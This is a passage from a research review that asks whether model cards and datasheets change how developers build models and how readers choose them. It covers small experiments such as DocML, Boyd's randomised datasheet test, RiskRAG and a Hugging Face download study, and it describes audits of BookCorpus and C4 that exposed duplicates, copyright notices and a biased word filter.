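Bhat and colleagues designed a tool called DocML to get developers to think about a model card while they were still building the model. It works in computational notebooks, which combine code, its results and written notes. The tool opens a panel beside the notebook with the headings of a model card. Moving the cursor over a heading shows a short explanation, and some headings link to a good example. The tool also links sections of the card to the relevant code, and warns users about empty sections when they export the card.

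Bhat and colleagues recruited 16 people who had built and shared at least one model, and randomly assigned eight to work with DocML and eight in an ordinary notebook. Everyone learned about the model card proposal beforehand, so the comparison measures what the tool adds for people who already know about model cards.

Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete card with three mistakes planted in it, and nobody told them about the mistakes. They had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks:

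1. Choose one of two models in the notebook and complete its documentation.
2. Build a new model from the same dataset, using different features of the data, and update the documentation.

| Result | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who wrote about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Planted mistakes corrected | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Participants whose card and notebook agreed after the first task | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

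The result on ethics is in the direction the designers hoped for, but it could easily be due to chance. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics in either group, random assignment would put all three in the same group one time in five. Because of a technical fault, one of the three had DocML only at the end of the second task. If we count that person as not having DocML, the result becomes two of seven with DocML against one of nine without it.

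The tool made no difference to how many mistakes people corrected. Almost everyone corrected just one of the three, with or without the links between card and code. This is disappointing, because one purpose of the links was to make such mistakes easier to find. The better agreement between card and notebook is convenient, but it comes mostly from storing the card's text inside the notebook, so there is only one copy to edit.

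DocML seemed to change what people paid attention to. Six of the eight people in the DocML group read the explanations of the sections, including those on fairness and caveats. People without the tool spent much of their time searching for the relevant code, and they mostly added information about how they had tested the model and how well it performed. People had only 20 minutes for each task, so attention to one subject left less time for others, and the DocML group tended to add fewer new sections overall. A company that introduced such a tool without giving people more time might get more documentation about ethics and less about testing.

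The three participants wrote fairly basic comments about ethics. Two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity. The third described the sensitive features in the data and how the model might affect two groups of people. These facts are useful to a reader, but Bhat and colleagues don't report that anyone removed race from a model after writing about it, or that the two groups of participants differed in which model they chose in the first task.

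The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing a heading from the effect of reading the explanation or the example. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is poorly suited to studying reminders, because they had just reminded every participant about model cards. They would have preferred to watch developers use the tool at work over a long period, but too few developers were writing model cards. Participants may also have filled in the ethics section because the researchers seemed to expect it, and a developer working alone might ignore the same heading after seeing it for several days.

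### Do writers do anything else differently?

To answer a datasheet question properly, a writer may have to ask a colleague, look through the data or run a test. The participants in Heger and colleagues' study rarely did any of this. When they didn't know an answer, they often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure. Some looked through existing documents, but only one asked somebody else, to confirm an answer.

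Only one of the 11 datasheets the researchers analysed had consistently detailed answers. Its author spent five or six hours on the exercise, one or two of them on the datasheet questions and the rest noting where the company already recorded the information. Most of the others spent half an hour to three hours in total. They were doing a favour for researchers and might have tried harder if the datasheet had been part of their job. Still, the questions alone didn't prompt people to look for missing facts.

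The evidence for changes to datasets and models is weaker still. The number of studies in which researchers observed such a change is zero out of five:

- Bhat and colleagues' participants built a new model because the task told them to.
- Nunes and colleagues' participants designed systems that nobody was going to build.
- Heger and colleagues report no changes to the datasets that people documented.
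- The remaining two studies, by Chang and Custis and by Miceli and colleagues, relied mainly on interviews, and neither tested a documentation tool.

Shen and colleagues' main results concern understanding, discussion and decisions, so they don't alter this picture.

Such changes may still happen. None of the five groups of researchers followed a dataset or model from before its developers saw the questions until after its release, so they had little chance of seeing one. In Google's Data Cards project, which Pushkarna and colleagues described in 2022, 12 teams produced 22 dataset cards, so teams can evidently complete such cards as part of their real work. But the count doesn't show what the teams would have done without the cards.

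Some practitioners say documentation has improved their work. In *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 people at AI companies, large technology corporations and consulting firms. One said that records of past lessons keep a company from repeating bad decisions. Another said that careful testing and documentation make a model less likely to do something unexpected. Both accounts are plausible, but the benefit in the second may come from the testing rather than the documentation.

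Writers may also notice a problem they lack the power to fix. For *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) spent several weeks at each of two companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria, that collect and label images for clients. They conducted 30 interviews in total, including with managers at other data companies and engineers who build image-recognition products. A client in Western Europe had asked the Bulgarian company for photographs of faces from five ethnic groups. The company's founder thought it "very debatable" whether five categories could cover people around the world, but clients set the categories and the company could not negotiate them.

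A datasheet for those photographs would have listed the five groups, and perhaps the founder's doubts about them. It wouldn't have changed the dataset unless somebody at the client company read the doubts and agreed. Getting the people who collected the images to reflect more would have achieved very little, because the founder had already seen the problem.

### Why careful writing is rare

Developers often have no career reason to write good documentation. Chang and Custis found that some engineers regarded it as non-technical work that wouldn't count towards a promotion. The founder of a start-up called documentation a luxury. A data scientist in Heger and colleagues' study said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Chang and Custis chose people whose jobs already involved documentation, so developers in general may be even less interested.

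Deadlines make this worse. An engineer in Barcelona told Miceli and colleagues that documentation wasn't part of any project plan, and that the company expected him to meet his deadlines without it. Documentation can also take up a large share of the budget for very short projects. An analyst at the Argentine company gave the example of a client who buys 80 hours of work, 20 of which would go to documentation.

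Clients seldom ask for documentation either. An intern who was auditing the Bulgarian company told the researchers that it would document its work more openly only if a customer demanded it, and that she had never heard of a customer doing so. Some clients discourage documentation by treating details of the product or the labelling process as trade secrets.

#### Unknown readers

Most of the participants in Heger and colleagues' study wrote documentation for themselves. They used terms that only their own team would understand, and they judged a documentation question by whether they needed the answer. One engineer said the team had never thought of documenting a dataset so that outsiders could understand it without asking. The participants had some reason to write this way, because only two of the 14 planned to share their dataset outside the company, and colleagues could always ask them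 about it.

Several participants recognised that problems arise when the people who could answer questions leave, and one was trying to get information out of a colleague who was about to retire. Poor documentation had already caused problems for another team, where somebody built a model from a dataset and nobody could establish where the data had come from. That team now keeps its own short datasheets alongside its code. The bad experience seems to have persuaded them to do this, without any help from a template.

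#### Unclear boundaries

Developers can find it hard to say what their dataset is. Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet for datasets that seldom change, but ten of Heger and colleagues' 14 participants chose to document data that arrives continuously. One wondered how to give a collection period for data the company had been gathering since it was founded. Others had combined several datasets and didn't know whether to describe the original data or the combined version.

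The housing office would face the same difficulty if it linked its repair requests to tenancy records and added new requests every day. It could write one datasheet for the requests, another for the tenancy records and a third for the combined table. If it wrote only the third, perhaps nobody would feel responsible for recording that the telephone requests were missing.

#### Writing after the fact

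The facts needed for a datasheet may be scattered among several teams by the time someone writes it. Data scientists who trained models often didn't know how others had collected the data, and trusted that they had done it properly. Engineers who handled the raw data struggled with questions about cleaning and labelling. Each person could fill in part of the form, and few asked for help with the rest. Many thought the code was the best record because notes go out of date. Code can show which records a team removed, but often not why, or whether anyone had asked the people described in the data for consent.

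Model cards are designed to describe a trained model, so developers write them late in the process. Developers could still change the model at that point, but it would take more work than changing it earlier.

#### Questions that seem irrelevant

A policy manager at a large technology company told Chang and Custis that teams found it very hard to see why a model card's questions were relevant to their work. Heger and colleagues found something similar for datasheets at a single company. This may explain some of the empty sections on Hugging Face, since a developer who sees no point in a question about social impact has little reason to answer it.

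#### Blame

Records can also be used against the people who do the work. At the Argentine company, a checker recorded the percentage of labels that a team got wrong and who was responsible for each mistake, even if the team had corrected it before the client noticed. Workers have good reason to be guarded in that kind of documentation. An engineer in Heger and colleagues' study hoped datasheets would instead reassure people who were afraid of being disciplined for using data wrongly. Whether documentation makes people guarded or reassures them probably depends on how managers respond the first time someone admits a mistake.

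### What might help

Researchers have suggested many ways to get better documentation, but they have tested very few of them.

| Change | Evidence | Measured or suggested? |
|---|---|---|
| Show card sections while people build the model | Three of eight wrote about ethics with DocML, none of eight without | Measured once, in a small experiment |
| Link the card to the code | Seven of eight people in the DocML group used the links, but the group corrected no more mistakes | Measured, with no gain in accuracy |
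| Explain how each question relates to harm | Heger and colleagues' participants often saw the connection once an interviewer prompted them | Observed in interviews, without a comparison |
| Fit the questions to the team and its data | Heger and colleagues' participants asked for this | Suggested |
| Name the intended readers | Heger and colleagues recommend it | Suggested |
| Put documentation in the project schedule | An engineer in Miceli and colleagues' study proposed it | Suggested |
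| Approve documented datasets faster | Heger and colleagues' participants said this would motivate them | Suggested |
| Train staff and win over senior managers | Chang and Custis's interviewees recommend it | Suggested |

Prompts during the work have the best evidence, but the case for them rests on three people.

Many writers favor fitting the template to the team, because somebody whose dataset will never leave the company shouldn't have to answer six questions about distribution. But some of the questions that Heger and colleagues' participants found least useful were about harm and unsuitable uses. If a company let each team remove whatever seemed irrelevant, the datasheets would be quicker to write but might lose the questions meant to make people reflect. It would be safer to let teams skip a question only when the facts about their dataset show that it doesn't apply. A team with no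 data about people could skip the questions on consent, for example, but every team would have to describe at least one use that it advises against.

Many participants also wanted software to fill in as much of the documentation as possible. Heger and colleagues accept this for simple facts such as privacy approvals, but not for questions that call for judgement.

Naming a datasheet's intended readers would be easy to try. If the first line of the office's datasheet named engineers in other cities as its readers, the writer might realise that those engineers wouldn't know what "routine" meant or that most older tenants telephone. Nobody in these studies tested whether such a line changes what people write.

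Support from managers may matter more than any change to the form. One product manager told Chang and Custis about presenting the team's model cards at a company meeting, after which other teams asked how to make their own. That company's leaders already supported transparency, so the same presentation might have had no effect at a company whose leaders cared only about the next release.

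## Do the people who use models and datasets read the documentation, and does it change their choices?

In experiments, most people open documentation when a researcher gives it to them, but many misunderstand what they read. Of 20 analysts who looked at an ordinary model card, eight couldn't correctly explain what the model did. There is some evidence that documentation affects what readers notice, but very little that it affects what they choose. In one randomised experiment, seven of 11 engineers given a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of 12 who weren't given one, but the difference could be due to chance. When researchers added detailed cards to 42 models in two batches, downloads rose by 29.0% in one batch but, in the other, rose no faster than those of similar models without new cards.

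### How people choose a model

Developers can choose a model without reading its documentation. In interviews for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), engineers commonly said they took models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta, partly because "the datasets are carefully cleaned". They were probably relying on the company's name more than on anything they had read, since leading companies publish little about their training data.

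Other developers do consult model cards. Most participants in the 2023 study of model names said they read the card to check a model's name. These answers are self-reported, and the participants were checking a fact about a model they had already found, so they may not have read the sections on limitations or unsuitable uses.

Some readers also have little patience. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 experts and 20 analysts about how they would use a card. One analyst expected to give up after 30 to 40 seconds if finding the information took too much effort. At about 240 words a minute, a person can read 160 words in 40 seconds, which is less than a third of the average card for a top 100 model on Hugging Face. Another analyst imagined having six or seven cards open at once and using them mostly to rule models out.

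One of the experts said that some people read all the documentation first, while others turn to it only when something goes wrong. People who wait may read the section on unsuitable uses too late. For example, another city's engineers might open the housing office's model card only after their own system has started missing urgent requests, and only then find the cause, a 22% error rate for short messages from second-language writers.

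### What readers understand

*Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) reports that understanding what a model does is one of the most common difficulties for people who reuse models. Crisan and colleagues saw how basic this difficulty can be among 20 analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Half programmed daily or weekly, and the other half rarely or never programmed.

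The researchers showed them a real Hugging Face card for a model that sorts sentences into positive and negative, and asked them to think aloud as they explored it. Eight of the 20 got the model's purpose wrong or couldn't state it:

- Four thought it sorted text in some general way and couldn't say what its answers would look like.
- Two thought that the general language model it was built from also sorted text into positive and negative.
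- One mistook the training dataset for the model.
- One couldn't give an answer.

Three of the 12 who answered correctly weren't sure they were right, so only nine of the 20 were both correct and confident. The analysts who programmed regularly responded much like those who didn't.

These results come from one card for one model. The card was hard to follow because some of the information was on a separate card for the general model and the text used terms only specialists would know. The experts had expected non-specialists to struggle, but Crisan and colleagues write that the confusion went beyond their expectations. A reader who doesn't know what a model is for can hardly judge whether a particular use is unsuitable.

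The analysts then tried a redesigned, interactive card. It began with a short summary in plain language, hid technical details until the reader asked for them, and displayed a warning when a test result came from very few examples. Readers could also type in their own sentences and see the model's output. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand.

Everyone saw the ordinary card first and then watched a demonstration of the new one, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The redesign also changed the wording, layout and interactive features at once. Crisan and colleagues think the interactive features helped mainly because of the careful layout and language around them. If so, developers could get part of the benefit with little work. The housing office, for example, could open its card with the sentence "This model sorts tenants' repair requests into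 urgent and routine."

#### Warnings that readers dismiss

The redesign helped much less with the sections on ethics and safety. It included example sentences about sensitive groups, but only four analysts thought such features could stimulate discussion. One agreed that unintended uses were important but asked how anyone would know what they were. Another took "bias" to be a technical term for a model that fits its training data too closely, and so could mistake a warning about discrimination for one about a routine engineering problem.

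The experts were just as sceptical about the original card's statement that its training data was "fairly neutral". One asked what that meant, and another called this kind of statement a cop-out. Two analysts worried instead that more detailed guidance on ethics might give readers a false sense of security.

Readers have good reason to skip the risk sections of model cards if most of them contain stock text. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 Hugging Face cards from July 2024 and found that only 14%, about 64,000, discussed risks. In 96% of those, the discussion was identical to one in a set of 2,672 cards. Readers who skip these sections because they expect repetition may miss a card with a specific warning.

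### Shorter and clearer documents

Short documents seem to help readers do a job faster and better. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) reports a test with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Participants wrote an email using either a long report on the risks and benefits of an AI use or a card covering the same subject. All three groups spent less time on the task with the card, on average, and wrote better emails. They also found the card easier to use. On a standard usability scale, developers gave the card 67 out of 100 and the report 59, while members of the public gave the card 63 and the report 49.

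This is a better test than asking people which document they like, because somebody judged the work they produced. It is also relevant to system cards of 200 pages or more, which most customers would find much harder to use than a short summary. But the card in this test contained enough information for the task. A specialist who wants to know how a company tested a model for cyberattack skills would still need the long version.

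Most tests of new documentation formats measure which format people prefer. In a pilot study for *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), about 21 practitioners compared the original documentation for three language models with a restructured version. They judged the restructured version better for quick understanding in 58 of 62 comparisons, and in nearly all cases said it was the one they would consult. People often say they would use a clear document, but the study didn't check whether these practitioners later did.

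About two thirds of the practitioners in that study also wanted one of the two most detailed versions. Readers might want a quick answer at the top and plenty of detail further down, which would explain both this preference and the analyst who gives up after 40 seconds. Crisan and colleagues' redesigned card had this structure, with a bulleted summary that readers could expand.

### A randomised test of a datasheet

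In her dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether having a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. She ran the experiment in July 2020 and published it as a paper the following year. The 23 participants, including eight students, worked with machine learning or were studying it, and had 3.5 years of experience on average.

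Each participant had about 25 minutes to consider whether and how to use a set of photographs for an invented client, a national chain of jewellery shops. The client wanted software to detect faces in its shops and, later, to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd had chosen the 171 photographs so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. A model trained on them might well make more mistakes with women and with people who don't appear to be white. The people in the photographs might not have agreed to this use, and the client's plan raised other problems, such as treating shoppers as suspects before they had done anything.

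Boyd randomly assigned 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well as the photographs and the client's brief. The datasheet answered Gebru and colleagues' questions. It stated that the photo-sharing website's users were mostly white and male and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented, but it didn't present consent as an ethical issue. It contained no warning about the client's plan.

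Participants thought aloud while Boyd recorded their screens. She then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| Result | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without a datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First raised an ethical issue during the task, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| First raised one in answer to a general question | 1 | 3 |
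| First raised one when asked about ethics directly | 2 | 5 |
| Never raised one | 1 | 0 |
| Considered replacing the dataset | 4 | 0 |
| Suggested having a person check the system's output | 2 | 4 |
| Considered stopping the project | 0 | 1 |

#### Opening the datasheet

Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least part of it without any encouragement. Boyd had planned to move people between the groups if too few read it. Three participants opened it, remarked on its length and went to look at something else, but all three came back when they had questions about the data. The participant who didn't read it was the only person in the experiment who never named an ethical issue, even when Boyd asked directly.

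The rate would probably be lower at work. Participants had only three things to look at, a researcher was listening, and they were paid with a $40 gift card. A developer comparing seven datasets before a deadline might open none of the datasheets. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that engineers will ignore such a document even when it is easy to find.

#### Noticing a problem

Without prompting, 64% of the people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue, compared with 33% of those without one. The difference is large, but the groups were small. If the same 11 people would have spoken up whichever group they were in, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about 22% of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test, p = 0.22). Boyd would have needed 40 to 50 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

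The details fit the idea that the datasheet made a difference. Of the seven people with a datasheet who spoke up, four first did so while reading it. The other three were looking at the photographs or the client's brief, as were all four who spoke up in the group without a datasheet. The whole gap between the groups therefore comes from people who were reading the datasheet at the time, although some might have noticed a problem later without it.

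The datasheet prompted participants to mention an ethical issue six times in total. Three of the mentions came during technical passages, such as the explanation of how the photographs were selected. One engineer wondered about the range of faces on the photo-sharing website and realised that the data might be biased. This supports the view that plain facts about a dataset can make readers think about harm, even without a section labelled "ethics".

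Another engineer read the whole datasheet in order, joking about the parts that didn't seem relevant to the job. Then the engineer read that nobody had analysed how using the data might affect the people in the photographs, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". The inventors of datasheets hoped for something very close to this reaction.

But asking people about ethics also worked. All 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one ethical issue by the end of the interview, three of them in answer to general questions and five when Boyd asked about ethics. A manager who asked the same question at the start of a project might get much of the benefit of a datasheet in one minute. Boyd suggests that organisations try this, but warns that people who hear the question at every meeting may eventually answer "no" automatically. Engineers may also need facts that a question can't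 supply, such as where the photographs came from, to judge how serious a problem is.

The timing may also have affected the results. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd were still in the news, so many participants were probably already thinking about race and policing. One participant without a datasheet mentioned Joy Buolamwini's work on face recognition within 90 seconds. Engineers might depend more on a datasheet for a problem that had received less attention, such as the missing telephone requests in the housing office's data.

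#### Changing the plan

All four people who considered replacing the dataset had a datasheet. If those four of the 23 participants would have considered it even without one, random assignment would have put them all in the datasheet group only about 4% of the time. This looks like stronger evidence than the result on noticing problems, but Boyd recorded many different proposals, and a split this uneven could easily appear in one of them by chance.

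Other proposals were more common among people without a datasheet. Four of them suggested having a person check the system's output, compared with two of those who had a datasheet. The only participant who considered stopping the project didn't have one either. People who have just read about a dataset's faults might be expected to suggest replacing it, while stopping the project is a response to the client's plan, which the datasheet didn't cover. The datasheet may have directed people's attention to the data without making them more cautious overall.

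Many of these ideas came up only in the interview, after Boyd had asked about the limits of the plan, and nobody had to carry them out. Noticing that a dataset is biased evidently doesn't guarantee a sensible response either, and people who noticed the same problem disagreed about the solution. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted the photographs to match the population of criminals. Two considered darkening the skin in photographs of white people. One dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ too, while the other looked for ways to automate it.

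### Choosing between two models

Rao and colleagues directly measured the choices of 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They had built RiskRAG, a tool that drafts a report on a model's risks from other models' cards and records of real incidents. The report links each risk to a possible use of the model and suggests ways to reduce that risk.

Participants read short descriptions of two similar models and picked one for a job, such as writing subtitles for broadcasts. They then read about an incident involving that kind of job and about the risks of both models, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice, with different pairs of models. The risk information came from the developers' own model cards in one round and from RiskRAG in the other.

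Among the 38 developers, 76% changed their choice after reading the ordinary cards and 82% after reading the RiskRAG reports, a difference of two people. Among the 40 designers, the figures were 62% and 70%, a difference of about three people. Media professionals didn't change their choices more often with RiskRAG. Rao and colleagues don't report a statistical test of these differences, which are small enough to be due to chance.

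The experiment can't show that even ordinary cards have a big influence on choices, despite the 76%, because everyone also read about an incident before reconsidering. In the task on describing photographs, for example, they learned that software had labelled a Black couple as "gorillas". Being invited to think again may also have changed some people's choices. To isolate the effect of the cards, the researchers would have needed a group that read about the incident and got the same invitation but no cards.

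The researchers had also deliberately chosen models of similar quality, so a person who switched from one to the other hadn't necessarily made a better or safer choice.

The participants' explanations are somewhat better evidence that the RiskRAG reports helped. Three of the researchers scored these explanations. Developers named more risks and more ways to reduce them after reading a RiskRAG report than after reading the ordinary cards, and designers named more risks and made better arguments. However, the RiskRAG reports listed risks and remedies, so some participants may only have been repeating what they had read.

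Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading about the risks. Rao and colleagues link this fall to more careful thinking. They describe it as larger with RiskRAG than with ordinary cards, but their test found no significant difference between the two. The fall could be an improvement if people had been overconfident, but it could also mean the extra information confused them.

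### Do better cards bring more downloads?

Volunteers in an experiment know they are being observed, so Liang and colleagues studied ordinary use by adding cards to real models on Hugging Face and counting the downloads. They picked 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded. All were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model, averaging 597 words. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, or about 28 hours for all 42.

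The researchers uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 in the next week. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after each upload. Downloads can change for other reasons, such as a holiday or a surge of interest in AI, so they also tracked 92 similar models that didn't get new cards.

#### How the comparison works

The method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the models with new cards and subtracts the change in the models without them. Liang and colleagues first divided each model's weekly downloads by its own average before the upload, so that a very popular model wouldn't swamp the rest. They then fitted this equation:

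Y = β₀ + (β₁ × Treated) + (β₂ × After) + (β₃ × Treated × After)

Y is a model's downloads relative to its earlier average. "Treated" is 1 for models with new cards and 0 for the others, and "After" is 1 for the weeks after the upload and 0 for the weeks before. Each part of the equation has a simple meaning:

- β₀ is the starting level of the models without new cards, which is 1 because of the division.
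- β₁ is the difference between the two groups at the start, which is 0 for the same reason.
- β₂ is the change in the models without new cards.
- β₃ is the extra change in the models with new cards, and so the estimated effect of the cards.

In the first batch, downloads of models without new cards rose by 2.4%, so β₂ is 0.024. Downloads of models with new cards rose by 2.2%, so β₂ + β₃ is 0.022. So β₃ is −0.002, meaning that downloads rose by 0.2 percentage points less for models with new cards. Someone who looked only at those models would have credited the cards with a 2.2% increase that was happening anyway.

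The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new cards. This assumption is reasonable for models that are similar in age and popularity, but it can fail in a small sample if one model suddenly becomes popular.

#### Two very different results

| Batch | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads (95% interval) | Change for models without new cards |
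|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | 2.2% (−1.5 to 5.9) | 2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) |
| Second | 16 | 29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) | No significant change |

Liang and colleagues conclude that detailed cards have a moderate positive effect. They suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden the effect in the first batch, because people download less during a holiday. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after each upload, so it can't easily explain why one batch showed a large rise in downloads and the other showed none.

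The overall answer depends heavily on how we combine the batches. If every model counts equally, the average rise among the 42 is about 12%. A more common method is to give more weight to the more precise result:

1. The first batch's interval is 7.4 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.9 points. The second batch's interval is 36.9 points wide, which implies about 9.4.
2. Each batch's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. That gives about 0.28 for the first batch and 0.011 for the second, so the first counts about 25 times as much.
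3. The weighted average of 2.2% and 29.0% is then about 3.2%, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.4% to 6.9%.

Even this figure overstates the cards' effect, because it doesn't subtract the change in downloads for models without new cards. It also may not describe either batch well, because two results this far apart would be rare if the true effect were the same in both. The second batch's interval is five times as wide as the first's, although the second batch had more than half as many models, so a few models with big jumps in downloads probably account for much of the 29.0%.

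Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) published the wider study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. The experiment appeared in the abstract of the earlier version but not in the journal abstract. This omission doesn't mean they withdrew the result, but the finding should carry less weight than the headline figure of 29.0% suggests.

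#### Popular models and longer cards

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent study, also found that popular models have longer cards but, like the earlier counts, can't show why. It analysed 66,909 Hugging Face models from February 2026, leaving out those that were very new, were smaller than 300 megabytes or had fewer than two "likes" from users. The most downloaded tenth had cards with a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the least downloaded four fifths.

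The card lengths of popular and unpopular models still overlap a great deal. If you picked one model at random from each group, the popular one would have the longer card about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also trained a program to tell the two groups apart using 26 features. Card length was the most useful, ahead of the model's size and its links to GitHub.

The popular cards also had more code examples and more links to software and papers. These help a developer get a model running, which is a good reason to download it. Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether a card describes limitations or unsuitable uses, so the study can't show whether readers prefer models with honest warnings.

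#### Why downloads don't measure safer use

Even a large, reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that people were using models more safely. A clear card could attract users by making a model easier to run, including users who skip the warnings and use it for something unsuitable. Download counts also don't show whether anyone opened the card. Wu and colleagues point out that the count includes automatic retrievals by other software, so a program that fetches the same model every night adds to the total even if nobody reads the card.

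A good warning may even reduce downloads. Suppose the housing office publishes its dataset, and engineers in a city with mostly elderly tenants read in the datasheet that telephone requests are missing. They realise the data would suit their city badly and look for something else. The datasheet has worked as Gebru and colleagues intended, but anyone judging it by downloads would think it had failed. To detect this kind of success, researchers would need to know which datasets people considered and rejected, and why.

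## Has documentation caught harmful data?

Documentation has exposed serious problems in at least two well-known datasets, BookCorpus and C4. In both cases, outside researchers wrote the documentation after developers had trained important models on the data. LAION-5B's creators published a full datasheet, but it didn't mention the links to child abuse images that a researcher found in 2023. Warnings and withdrawals don't reliably stop people from using a dataset. Two datasets of people's images were withdrawn by their creators in 2019, but more than 100 papers published in 2020 used one of them. Datasheets might do the most good before release, but teams seldom leave a public record of problems they catch privately.

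| Dataset | What was wrong | Who found it | Did documentation lead to the finding? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Duplicates, copyright notices, too many romance novels | Outside researchers | Yes, when they filled in a datasheet | No reported change |
| C4 | A filter that removed minority dialects; answers to test questions | Outside researchers | Yes, when they searched the data to document it | They released a version without the filter |
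| The Pile | Pirated books | Its makers, who knew the source | No, the datasheet recorded a known fact | A rights group later forced the books' withdrawal |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Racist and misogynistic labels | Outside researchers | No | The creators withdrew it |
| LAION-5B | Links to child abuse images | An outside researcher | No, but the dataset's safety tags helped | Its makers withdrew it and released a cleaned version |

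### Documenting and auditing

Documenting a dataset means writing down what you know about it, while auditing means searching it for problems you may not know about. Suppose 200 tenants had typed their building's entry code into their requests so that a plumber could get in. The housing office could still truthfully write in its datasheet that a script removed names and flat numbers. If the writer didn't know about the codes, the datasheet wouldn't mention them. Somebody would have to search the 60,000 requests for words such as "code" and "key" to find them.

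People who use automated tools to collect data see very little of it. Reading the captions in LAION-5B at one a second, without a break, would take more than 180 years.

Dataset creators can answer some datasheet questions from memory, such as who paid for the dataset. They have to search the data to properly answer others, such as whether it contains duplicates or offensive material. But they can complete the datasheet without searching, by answering "not as far as we know".

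Even a thorough search can miss bias. Gebru and colleagues point out that finding it often requires demographic information about the people in the data, which the dataset's creators may not have.

### BookCorpus

Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built BookCorpus from free books on Smashwords, a website for self-published ebooks, to match scenes in films with passages in novels. Other developers then used the books to train more than 30 language models, including Google's BERT. The creators had published only a short paragraph about the dataset and six statistics, such as the number of books (11,038).

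About six years later, Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, worked through the datasheet questions for BookCorpus. The creators no longer offered it for download, so the two researchers got the files through a security flaw in the creators' website. Several questions sent them back to the data:

| Question | What they did | What they found |
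|---|---|---|
| Are there errors or redundancies? | Compared file names, then the texts themselves | Only 7,185 different books; 2,930 of them appeared more than once |
| Is any information missing? | Checked the length of each file | 98 empty files; 655 files below the creators' own minimum of 20,000 words |
| Might any of it offend? | Searched for words on a public list of obscene terms | 537,878 different sentences with at least one such word, some of them harmless |

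About 35% of the files were extra copies of books already in the dataset. Anyone documenting it from the published description would have repeated the figure of 11,038 books, and readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

While searching BookCorpus for stray text, Bandy and Vincent also found copyright notices. One sentence, which appeared 111 times, forbade redistributing the book for any purpose, commercial or not. They concluded that distributing BookCorpus had violated the copyright restrictions on many of the books.

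The datasheet was only partly responsible for that finding. In 2016, a journalist at *The Guardian* had already reported that the researchers hadn't asked the books' authors and that many of the books carried copyright declarations. Bandy and Vincent added counts and put the evidence where a developer might look for it. They also had to add their own question to the datasheet to discover that romance made up 26.1% of BookCorpus, compared with 16.0% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021.

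Bandy and Vincent don't report that anyone changed a dataset or a model because of their work. Their datasheet came too late to affect BERT, and the creators of BookCorpus had already taken the dataset down. Their study is still the clearest example of datasheet questions leading people to discover something. But the two researchers had set out to find problems and had a paper to publish, whereas the busy employees in Heger and colleagues' study often left similar questions unanswered.

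### C4

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, contains the text of 365 million web pages. Its creators started with a snapshot of the web from April 2019 and applied several filters. One filter removed every page with any word from a public list of "bad" words. The creators described this openly and accurately.

The description doesn't show what the filter removed. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset without the filter and compared the two versions. According to a program that estimates dialect, the filter had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Much of the removed text was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% were in groups of largely sexual pages, while other groups concerned science, medicine,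 law or politics. The program had learned dialects from tweets, so the exact percentages for web pages are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

Dodge and colleagues also found that C4's largest source was Google's patent website, and that the dataset included text from US military sites. C4 contained nearly 25% of the expected answers for one summarising test. None of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed this kind of overlap.

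Some of the usual documentation questions didn't suit a collection this large. For instance, nobody could identify the people who had written its 365 million pages. Dodge and colleagues recommend describing where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. Documentation can easily omit what was removed, because a writer can truthfully answer a question about cleaning by just naming the filter.

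C4's auditors thought the dataset probably contained personal information and copyrighted text, but left it to others to measure how much. Audits and datasheets both depend on somebody thinking to ask the right question.

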